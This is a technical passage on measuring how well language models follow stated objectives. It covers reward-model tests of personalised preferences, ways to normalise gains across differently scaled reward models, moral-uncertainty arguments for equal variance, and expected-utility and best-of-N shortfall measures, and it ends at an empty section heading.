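An obedience score assumes that the scorer can adjust its standards to the user's request. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 288 invented users. Each profile combined one of 18 sets of values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 combinations of style preferences: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, warm or cold. GPT-4o wrote replies to 24 questions from opposing value positions, then rewrote them in different styles. This produced 165,888 pairs in which one reply suited the user better. Two trained reward models and four language-model judges had to pick the better-suited reply.

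The best scorer was right 42% of the time without a profile, about 75% of the time with the full profile of around 200 statements about values and four about style, and over 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. The last figure is high largely because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant statements. It shows that the pairs have a recognisable answer, and the drop to 75% with the full profile suggests that scorers struggle to find the relevant statements among the rest. An objective like "Be funny" is much easier to find than one statement in 200, but an objective buried in a long prompt could cause the same problem.

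Ghate and colleagues also compared pairs of replies in which one matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the profile didn't say which mattered more, the scorers favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. A scorer given "be correct and brief" might likewise mostly reward brevity, which is another reason to score each objective separately.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that imply a preference through a situation. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. Each of the 1,097 questions has four responses in different styles. Each response is paired with the prompt it fits best, and that prompt has three wordings. The table compares two large language models used as judges with the highest-scoring trained reward model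 among the 24 scorers tested. The last column shows how often a scorer ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings.

| Scorer | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (judge, ranks all four together) | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (judge, scores each separately) | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
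| DeepSeek-V3.2 (judge, ranks all four together) | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (judge, scores each separately) | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best judge matched the reward model's accuracy, but it is much larger and was far less stable. Guessing would get 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right, and even the top models make many mistakes. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses. A direct instruction may also be easier to score than an implied one.

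A scorer can also do well on such tests without adapting to the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets a particular user's requirements with one that deliberately ignores them. Its main test leaves out the user's profile because adding raw profiles made standard reward models worse. Gemini-3-Flash, used as a judge, still picked the right response in up to 75.9% of pairs, about the same as the best scorer in EVALUESTEER when given a full profile.

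The scorer had no information about the users, so it can't have adapted to them. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to an overlap between personal requirements and general quality, and human raters did rate the rejected responses about half a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A scorer can therefore seem to reward obedience without using the instruction. Scoring the same responses again without the instruction tests for this. If the rankings barely change, the scores probably reflect general quality.

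## Putting different objectives on one scale

Suppose a suite of reward models gives a language model's replies the average scores below. The second row is the standard deviation of the baseline scores, which measures how far individual replies typically fall from the average.

| Prompt | Correctness | Humour | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Baseline standard deviation | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
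| "Be correct" | 4.0 | −1.1 | 0.55 |
| "Be funny" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| "Be brief" | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |

The requested gains are 2.0 for correctness, 1.0 for humour and 0.2 for brevity. The correctness gain is ten times the brevity gain, but the baseline correctness scores are also 40 times as spread out as the brevity scores. The tenfold difference therefore reflects the reward models' scales more than how well the language model follows each request.

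### Arbitrary units and arbitrary zeros

A utility keeps its meaning if we multiply it by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. The expected utility becomes

$$E[au+b]=a\,E[u]+b$$

so whichever set of replies had the higher expected utility before still has it. Comparisons between two differences on the same scale also survive. Comparisons between scales don't. Multiplying every humour score by ten would turn the gain of 1.0 into 10.0 without improving a single joke.

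Economists have the same problem when they compare different people's preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as Bob's between beer and vodka.

Training on comparisons also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. If we call it $c(x)$, adding it to every score changes none of the differences:

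$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)+c(x)$$

$$R'(x,y_1)-R'(x,y_2)=R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore the same for $R'$ as for $R$.

The Bradley-Terry loss fixes the unit of the scores, because doubling every score would change the predicted choices. That unit measures how predictably annotators choose between replies, not how much better one reply is, so equal raw gains on two Bradley-Terry models don't necessarily mean equal improvements. For example, annotators could agree almost unanimously that one reply is slightly shorter, but split over whether another is much funnier.

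*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the variance of reward scores into a part between prompts and a part between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, it was −0.01, which is effectively zero (the estimate can fall below zero by chance). On the older HelpSteer data, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 scorers and 0.26 for the human ratings.

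The undetermined constant can't fully explain the pattern. Three of the six reward models learned from ratings, which should fix the level of the scores, and their shares were 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57. Two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.46 and 0.50 on HelpSteer2. Much of the pattern also remained when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, so some of it must come from the responses.

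Language models can rank differently by average raw score when they are given different prompts. In one test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five models different mixes of prompts and ranked them by that average. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of 20 trials. Every model, and every version of the request, should therefore get the same prompts.

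### Six ways to express a gain

In the table below, $b$ is the baseline average, $m$ is the average under the request, and $\sigma$ is the baseline standard deviation. The min-max row takes its range from the four prompts in the example. The last two rows also assume that scores follow a normal distribution with the baseline's spread and, for the log-sigmoid, that applying the formula to the averages is accurate enough.

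| Method | Formula | Correctness | Humour | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | $m-b$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ratio | $(m-b)/b$ | +100% | −100% | +33% |
| z-score | $(m-b)/\sigma$ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Min-max | $(m-b)/(\text{max}-\text{min})$ | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Win rate (50% = no change) | share of replies that beat a baseline reply | 64% | 92% | 92% |
| Log-sigmoid | change in $\log\sigma(R-R_{\text{ref}})$ | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

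Correctness comes first under three methods and last under the other three.

**Difference from baseline.** Subtracting the baseline score for the same question cancels $c(x)$, so it is worth doing whatever other adjustments are made. Because it doesn't change the units, the result can be used to compare scores within one objective, such as whether "be hilarious" raises humour more than "be funny" does, but not to tell whether the language model follows requests for humour better than requests for brevity.

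Subtraction also removes real differences in response quality between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts. With raw scores, the selected responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt before selecting. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but hid the fact that some prompts had better responses than others, and the average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. Similarly, a one-point gain over the baseline doesn't show whether the baseline replies were very bad or excellent.

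The ratio to baseline is the change divided by the baseline, which gives an easily read percentage with no units. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) used this ratio in a study of restless bandits, a mathematical model for sharing a limited resource among many people whose circumstances keep changing. In the paper's main application, health workers in India could phone 210 of the 2,100 people in a maternal health programme each week. A language model wrote reward functions in code to carry out requests such as prioritising older people and people on low incomes.

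Each request had its own scoring function, and the scales varied a lot. Verma and colleagues therefore expressed the score of a new reward function $R$ relative to the default one, $R^*$:

$$\frac{s(R)-s(R^*)}{s(R^*)}$$

This makes sense in their setting because the underlying utility counts the weeks in which people engage with the programme, so a utility of zero means no engagement and a 10% higher utility means 10% more weeks of engagement.

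Reward scores have no such zero. The humour baseline in the example is −1.0, so a rise to 0.0 is calculated as a loss of 100%. Dividing by the absolute value would fix the sign, but the percentage would still be arbitrary. If we add 2 to every humour score, the same rise becomes a gain of 100%, and if we add 11, it becomes a gain of 10%. If the baseline is zero, the percentage is undefined.

**z-score.** The z-score measures the gain in standard deviations. Neither the unit nor the zero of the reward model affects it, since multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both the gain and the standard deviation by ten. Applied to the whole example, it gives these changes from the baseline:

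| Prompt | Correctness | Humour | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be correct" | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| "Be funny" | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| "Be brief" | −0.25 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Correctness has the largest requested gain in raw points but the smallest relative to the typical variation among baseline replies. Its two-point rise is half the typical variation in correctness, whereas the 0.2-point rise in brevity is twice the typical variation in brevity.

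Researchers who train models on several rewards at once use z-scores for much the same reason. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward for agreement among a model's answers with one for the model's certainty. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising, the certainty reward influenced training roughly ten times as much as the agreement reward, and accuracy was lower.

It also matters whether rewards are added before or after they are normalised. Suppose a model writes two replies, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. The worse reply earns neither, and the better one earns either one or both. Normalising the totals gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so earning both rewards counts for no more than earning one. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately and then adds them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better reply earns both.

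The main weakness of the z-score is that it depends on which replies are used to calculate the standard deviation. Pooling replies to every question adds the variation between questions, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found to be 34% to 64% of the variance, depending on the reward model. At those shares, gains would look 19% to 40% smaller with the pooled standard deviation than with the standard deviation within questions. In the example, if half of the variance in correctness lies between questions, switching from the pooled standard deviation to the one within questions raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.7.

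The standard deviation also depends on the language model. If a model's baseline jokes are all about equally good, their scores have a small standard deviation, so a slight improvement can produce a large z-score. When comparing two language models, it is better to divide both models' gains on an objective by the same standard deviation, computed from a shared pool of replies, than to divide each model's gain by its own.

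**Min-max range.** This method sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

It is easy to read and, like the z-score, removes the unit and the zero point. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses it to compare training runs whose rewards have different scales, and also reports plain accuracy where available.

This method is fragile because the two extreme scores set the scale for all the others. *EmoReward* (2026), which compares seven systems for generating video, warns that small raw differences can become large normalised ones and that the results don't carry over to another set of systems. Suppose we add a fifth prompt to the running example, "answer in one word", with an average brevity score of 1.05. The brevity range doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, and the gain from "be brief" halves from 0.80 to 0.40, even though the replies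 to "be brief" haven't changed.

Sample size has a similar effect if the endpoints come from individual replies. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with ten replies and 5.0 with a hundred, so using the larger sample would shrink the normalised gain by almost 40%.

If an objective gives every option the same score, the formula divides by zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, avoids this by giving all the options the same small score, so the objective does not affect the ranking.

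Fixing the endpoints in advance solves most of these problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales benchmark results so that one reference model scores 0 and a stronger one scores 1, and allows scores outside that range. Adding a new model then doesn't change the scale, but results are comparable only if they use the same two reference models.

Another option is the **win rate**, which is how often a reply to the request scores higher than a reference reply to the same question. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the win rate stays the same if the reward model's scores change but its ranking of replies doesn't. This makes it the safest way to combine Bradley-Terry models with models trained on ratings. The wins are still based on a reward model's scores, though, and people might disagree with them.

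Ignoring the size of the gap is also a weakness, because it makes large gains hard to tell apart. Under the table's assumptions, a gain of two standard deviations wins 92% of the time, and doubling that gain raises the win rate only to 99.8%. Comparing against a higher-scoring reference leaves more room for large gains to show. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) counted a helpfulness win only if a response beat the 85th percentile of the original model's responses, and used the 95th percentile for harmlessness. Against the 85th percentile, the humour request in the example would raise the win rate from 15% to about 83%.

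**Log-sigmoid transform.** Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also propose a transformation for Bradley-Terry scores:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R_{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, not a standard deviation, and the utility is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers the response to a reference. Subtracting the reference's score is essential because otherwise the undetermined constant would change where each prompt falls on the curve. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference.

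The curve is nearly straight below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose annotators would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The raw scores differ by 2.3 points, as much as the gap between a 50% preference and a 91% preference. The transformed scores differ by only 0.01. If the reference was already good, a reader would probably notice little difference between the two responses, and a reward model may not reliably tell them apart.

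The transformed scores can also be added to combine objectives. If a response is "good" on an objective when it beats the reference, and the judgements on each objective are independent for a given response, the sum is the log probability that the response is good on all of them. A response with a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives has the same total raw score as one with chances of 45% and 99%, but the first has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second only 45%.

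But the transform doesn't put the objectives on one scale. In the example, correctness still comes first and brevity last, much as in the raw scores. The formula treats one point as the same change in an annotator's preferences for every reward model. That isn't true of models trained on ratings, such as ArmoRM, whose scores aren't log-odds. Even for Bradley-Terry models, the formula brings back the problem that annotators may agree more easily about one quality than another.

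### The case for equal variance

The z-score and the min-max range both remove arbitrary units, so choosing between them requires another argument. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed one for moral uncertainty, where someone must make decisions while unsure which of several moral theories is right. They start from the principle of "equal say", that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence on that person's decisions. By analogy, no objective in a reward-model suite should dominate an average across objectives merely because of its scale.

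They start with a case in which equalising the theories' ranges gives a badly wrong answer. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family with a lie. Equalising the ranges makes the lie as bad, on the second theory, as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. The method therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

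The second theory has this power because it puts almost every option at one extreme or the other. A reward model for safety could score replies in the same way. Suppose it gives five replies a 0 and five a 1, while a humour model gives one reply a 0, one a 1 and eight a 0.5. Both sets of scores have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22. After min-max scaling, a typical difference in safety would count more than twice as much as a typical difference in humour, an advantage that equalising the variance would remove.

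Their more general argument is geometric. Imagine a graph with one axis for each option, so that a list of $n$ scores is a single point. Lists that give every option the same score lie on a diagonal line, and they have no influence on any choice. The further a point is from that line, the more say it has. The distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(u_j-\bar u)^2}=\sqrt{n}\times\text{standard deviation}$$

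where $u_j$ is the score of option $j$ and $\bar u$ is the average. With two options, scores of −4 and 1 lie 3.5 units from the line, while scores of 3 and 4 lie 0.7 units from it. Giving both lists equal say means rescaling them to the same distance, and therefore to the same standard deviation.

The result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance means the largest single deviation, the same argument supports equalising the range. If it means the sum of the absolute deviations, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously right, although it has the advantage of treating all directions alike.

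They therefore add an argument from voting power. Suppose a person becomes very slightly more confident in one theory. Theories could be said to have equal say if the expected improvement in the person's decisions, measured by that theory, is the same whichever theory it is. They prove that only giving the theories equal variance satisfies this condition. If equal say depends only on the chance of changing the decision, and not on how much the change matters, a different measure of spread should be equalised instead.

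*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves a similar result for training language models. If $K$ rewards are uncorrelated and each is divided by its own standard deviation, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the combined training signal. With three rewards, each correlation is 0.58, regardless of the rewards' original scales.

### Duplicates, stakes and importance

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that adding a duplicate of an existing option changes the variance, and so can change the verdict, although the duplicate offers nothing new. For example, if two replies score 0 for humour and two score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5. Adding six copies of a reply that scored 0 reduces it to 0.4, so a one-point gain rises from 2.0 standard deviations to 2.5. The range stays at 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator on the normalisation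 work, lists this as an advantage of min-max but reports that no method was clearly superior in every respect.

This objection is weaker for sampled replies than for moral choices. If a model writes the same unfunny reply eight times out of ten, that repetition is part of how the model behaves, and the standard deviation should reflect it. The objection is serious only if a researcher assembles the pool of replies by hand.

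Gustafsson's main objection applies to the range as well as the variance, and it does affect the measurement. Adapted to replies, it goes like this. For each of two questions, a researcher must choose between two replies, using normalised scores:

| Question | Reply | Correctness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a researcher compares replies A and B on two questions, where correctness matters slightly more on question 1 and humour slightly more on question 2. On question 1, A scores one point higher on correctness and B scores three points higher on humour. On question 2, A scores one point higher on humour and B scores three points higher on correctness. If the researcher normalises each question separately, the one-point and three-point differences become equal, so A wins both times, even though it averages 3 on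 each objective and B averages 4.

Normalising within each question hides the fact that more is at stake for one objective than for the other. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to normalise across all decisions, partly for this reason. Gustafsson replies that options no longer available shouldn't affect a choice, but that has little force here, because a researcher who is measuring gains isn't making a sequence of choices. A reasonable compromise is to subtract the baseline separately for each question, then divide by one standard deviation per objective:

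$$z_k=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{m_{qk}-b_{qk}}{s_k}, \qquad s_k^2=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}s_{qk}^2$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, $m_{qk}$ and $b_{qk}$ are the requested and baseline averages for question $q$ on objective $k$, and $s_{qk}$ is the standard deviation of the baseline replies to that question. The subtraction removes the undetermined constant, and using the same $s_k$ for every question preserves the difference between questions with much room for humour and those with hardly any.

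No choice of standard deviation can show how much an objective matters. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. The natural comparison gives 100 human lives a value of 100 on both theories. If the world also contains 800 animals, the total is still 100 on the first theory but 500 on the second. Equalising the ranges reduces that 500 to 100, which cuts the value of the human lives on the second theory to 20. Equalising the variance causes the same distortion, because it rules out more being at stake on one theory than on another.

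One standard deviation of correctness might separate a good answer from one with a minor slip if the model is nearly always right, but on a medical question it might separate a safe dose from a dangerous one. The gains of 2.0 for humour and brevity in the example mean that both requests moved the replies equally far relative to their usual variation. Finding out whether users would value the two changes equally would require asking them.

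## Expected utility and the shortfall from the best response

Asking for humour changes how likely a model is to write each possible reply, so the result of the request is an average. Let $\pi(y\mid q{+}i)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ to question $q$ with instruction $i$, and let $u_k(q,y)$ be the normalised score of that response on objective $k$. The expected utility is

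$$V_k(q,i)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid q{+}i)\,u_k(q,y)$$

Nobody can add up every possible response, so researchers sample $N$ of them and take the plain average:

$$\hat V_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u_k(q,y_j)$$

The probabilities drop out of the second formula because likely responses turn up more often in the sample.

If the user names several objectives with preference weights $w_k$, the expected utility is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k V_k$. We can average each objective separately and then combine the averages. The same shortcut fails for the best response. Suppose correctness and humour have equal weight and a model writes three replies:

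| Reply | Correctness | Humour | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The highest correctness score and the highest humour score average 0.85, but the best single reply, C, scores only 0.60. That is slightly above the average of 0.53. To find what the model could have achieved, we have to score whole replies on the weighted sum.

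### Why one reply is not enough

In the example from the previous section, "be correct" raised correctness by half a standard deviation. If a researcher compares one reply to that prompt with one baseline reply, the baseline reply scores higher 36% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. With ten replies to each prompt, the baseline has the higher average 13% of the time, and with 50 replies, less than 1% of the time.

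Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation directly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. An automated scorer built for this creativity test rated originality, and a script counted the ideas. Differences between responses from the same model to the same prompt made up 11% of the variance in originality, and the choice of prompt made up 36%. For the number of ideas, differences between responses made up 34% and the choice of prompt 4%. The prompt had little effect on the number of ideas, as expected, since none of the versions asked for more. But a researcher with one response per prompt could easily have mistaken chance variation for an effect of the prompt.

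One reply per question is less of a problem when there are many questions, because chance variation averages out. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of scores varied by less than one point between runs. The least stable benchmark, with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, had only 100 questions. A single reply per question can therefore give a decent average over a large test, but it can't show how a model responds to one question or how good its best reply would have been.

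### Forecasting the average from the prompt

Estimating a model's average score by sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that score from the prompt alone, before the model writes anything. They had five open models answer each of 4,000 prompts 32 times, and averaged the scores from each of three reward models. They then converted every prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and used half of the prompts to fit a linear formula that predicts the average scores from those numbers.

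The table shows how accurately the formula forecast the other half, and each cell gives the range over the five language models. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between prompts that the forecast explains. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than always guessing the overall average, and negative for one worse than that.

| Reward model | All prompts | General chat | Maths | Instruction following |
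|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 |

It is surprising that this works, because all three reward models learned from comparisons. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so in theory the average score on a prompt could be anything. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that reward models may end up with a single scale across prompts because they train on many prompts with only a few responses each.

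That also means the formula may only forecast how a reward model treats a type of prompt, not how well the language model answers it. A second experiment counts against this. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which of the five models should answer each prompt. The constant cancels out here because the models are compared on the same prompt. With all three reward models, choosing by forecast gave a better trade-off between reward and compute than using one model throughout or choosing at random. It also worked on multiple-choice questions scored with an answer key instead of a reward model.

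The forecasts are too weak to replace sampling here. They explained at most 27% of the variation among instruction-following prompts. The experiment also didn't include pairs of prompts that differ only in the requested objective, so it is unknown whether a formula like this could forecast a requested gain.

An average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. A model that always scores 0.4 has the same expected utility as one that scores 1 on 40% of its replies and 0 on the rest. Someone who will read only one reply may prefer the first model, but someone willing to generate ten and pick the best should prefer the second.

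### Choosing a reference

Suppose replies to "be funny" have an expected utility of 0.5 for humour. Whether that is good depends on what we compare it with.

| Reference | What the gap measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | How far the request moved the replies | Ignores how much further they could have moved |
| Best of $N$ samples | How much better the model's best replies are than its typical ones | Grows with $N$ and includes scoring errors |
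| Stronger model | How far the model lags behind another | Mixes ability with following the objective |
| Known optimum | The distance from a perfect result | Exists for few objectives, and may be out of the model's reach |

The gap from the baseline is the requested gain. The other three gaps are shortfalls, and they can differ a lot for the same replies.

Results are clearest when the best response is known. In *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes some mistakes more than others, the model should refuse half of the questions. With no additional prompt, all four models in one experiment answered more than 70% of the questions, so each must have answered at least 40% of those it should have refused. A simple hint about refusing changed this substantially, which means the models were able to refuse more often than they had without it. A request for a funny explanation of why the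 sky is blue has no such best response.

The tower-building study by Everitt and colleagues combines a floor and a ceiling in one number:

$$\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it fails part of the task. No model performed perfectly when it had to plan two towers and build them despite random disruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on this measure.

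We can adapt the formula to a stated objective by using the average score under the baseline prompt as the floor and the highest score among $N$ samples as the ceiling. If baseline replies average 0.3 for humour, replies to "be funny" average 0.5 and the best reply scores 0.8, the request produced 40% of the available improvement. The ratio is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together, because a small change in either can then change the ratio a lot.

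### Why the shortfall grows with the number of samples

If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for humour, their mean is 0.5 and the best scores 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.3. If the researcher had sampled only two of these replies, the better one would have scored below 0.8 half the time. Of the six possible pairs, the better reply scores 0.4 in one, 0.6 in two and 0.8 in three, which averages 0.667.

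Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give the general formula. With $n$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)}$, the expected best of $k$ samples is estimated by

$$\hat B_k=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}u_{(i)}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ replies from $n$, and $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ counts the choices in which reply $i$ is the best. The formula uses every possible group of $k$ replies, so it wastes none of the data. For the four replies it gives:

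| Samples ($k$) | Expected best | Mean | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

The model's replies are the same in every row, so the shortfall grows only because a larger group is more likely to include a very good reply. For normally distributed scores, the expected best is about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean with four samples, 1.5 with ten, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand. The shortfall keeps growing as $N$ increases, but more and more slowly. A shortfall is therefore hard to interpret without its $N$, and a fair comparison of two models requires the same $N$ for both.

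A small shortfall isn't necessarily a good result either, because a model that writes four equally dull replies, each scoring 0.3, has no shortfall. The expected utility and the best score should appear alongside it. Grok 4.1 illustrates why both matter. In the plastic-bottle experiment, it came third for average originality but produced 66 of the top 1% of responses, more than five times as many as expected by chance. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples to measure how often exceptional responses occur.

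The best score also partly reflects random error, because picking the highest of many scores favours replies that the reward model overrates. If four replies were equally funny and their scores differed only by random error, one would still score highest and the shortfall would be positive.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school maths problems up to 512 times each and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. The chosen answers' accuracy against the answer key peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The chosen answers' reward scores can only go up as samples are added, so the measured shortfall would have kept growing while the supposed best answers got worse.

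A win rate cannot show whether the shortfall is real if it comes from the same reward model that chose the best reply. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, according to that model, the best of $n$ samples beats a fresh sample with probability $n/(n+1)$. With 64 samples, that is 98.5%, because the fresh sample has a 1 in 65 chance of being the highest of the 65. This would be true even if the reward model scored replies at random. It is safer to choose the best reply with one reward model and score it with a different one, or with human readers. If the chosen reply is no better than average on the second scorer, the shortfall was probably noise.

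### Rational value risk

The largest direct measurement of a shortfall comes from Qian and He, who call it rational value risk. They define it as the expected utility of a rational strategy, one that maximises expected utility, minus the expected utility of what the model actually does:

$$\mathcal{R}=E[U(\text{rational answer})]-E[U(\text{model's answer})]$$

For mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of unit tests gives each answer a utility of 1 or 0, and the rational strategy gets 1 by assumption. For conversation, a language-model judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, and the model's answer gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows the rational answer to a conversational prompt, so Qian and He use answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, as a stand-in.

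Four open models answered every prompt 64 times. On the two conversational benchmarks, UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval, either the tested model judged its own answers or DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as an external judge. The table gives the estimated gap, where lower is better.

| Benchmark and scorer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, external judge | 0.221 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.122 |
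| UltraFeedback, self-judged | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| AlpacaEval, external judge | 0.402 | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.079 |
| AlpacaEval, self-judged | 0.122 | 0.133 | 0.007 | −0.002 |
| GSM8K (school maths), answer key | 0.220 | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| MATH (harder maths), answer key | 0.530 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.062 |
| HumanEval (code), unit tests | 0.569 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.270 |
| MathArena (competition maths), answer key | 0.997 | 0.913 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

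Qian and He also tested commercial models on MathArena. GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, fell 0.431 short.

Not all of these gaps come from poor reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B left out the box that the MATH prompt required around the final answer in 27.7% of its responses. These were marked wrong, which accounts for about half of its 0.530 gap. For the conversational results, Qian and He suggest that self-judging models may prefer their own answers, but the component scores mostly suggest another explanation. Qwen2.5-7B rated its own UltraFeedback answers at 0.533, only slightly above the external judge's 0.504. The score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers changed more, falling from 0.713 with the external judge to 0.567 when Qwen judged them. Qwen may be too weak a judge to recognise better answers, or DeepSeek-V4-Flash may favour answers from its own family.

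Several changes to training and sampling reduced the gap. For Tülu-3-8B on UltraFeedback with the external judge, it fell from 0.675 after training on example answers to 0.219 after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on MATH fell from 0.451 to 0.212 when it took a majority vote over 32 answers per problem instead of two. Longer reasoning also helped, mostly within the first 256 tokens. Tülu's gap on GSM8K fell from 0.858 with no reasoning to 0.152 with 256 tokens and 0.123 with 2,048.

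Qian and He conclude that temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, has little effect, but this holds for only two of the three models they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the gap rose from 0.344 at temperature 0 to 0.530 at temperature 1, so anyone reporting an expected utility should state the temperature.

### How precise the estimate is

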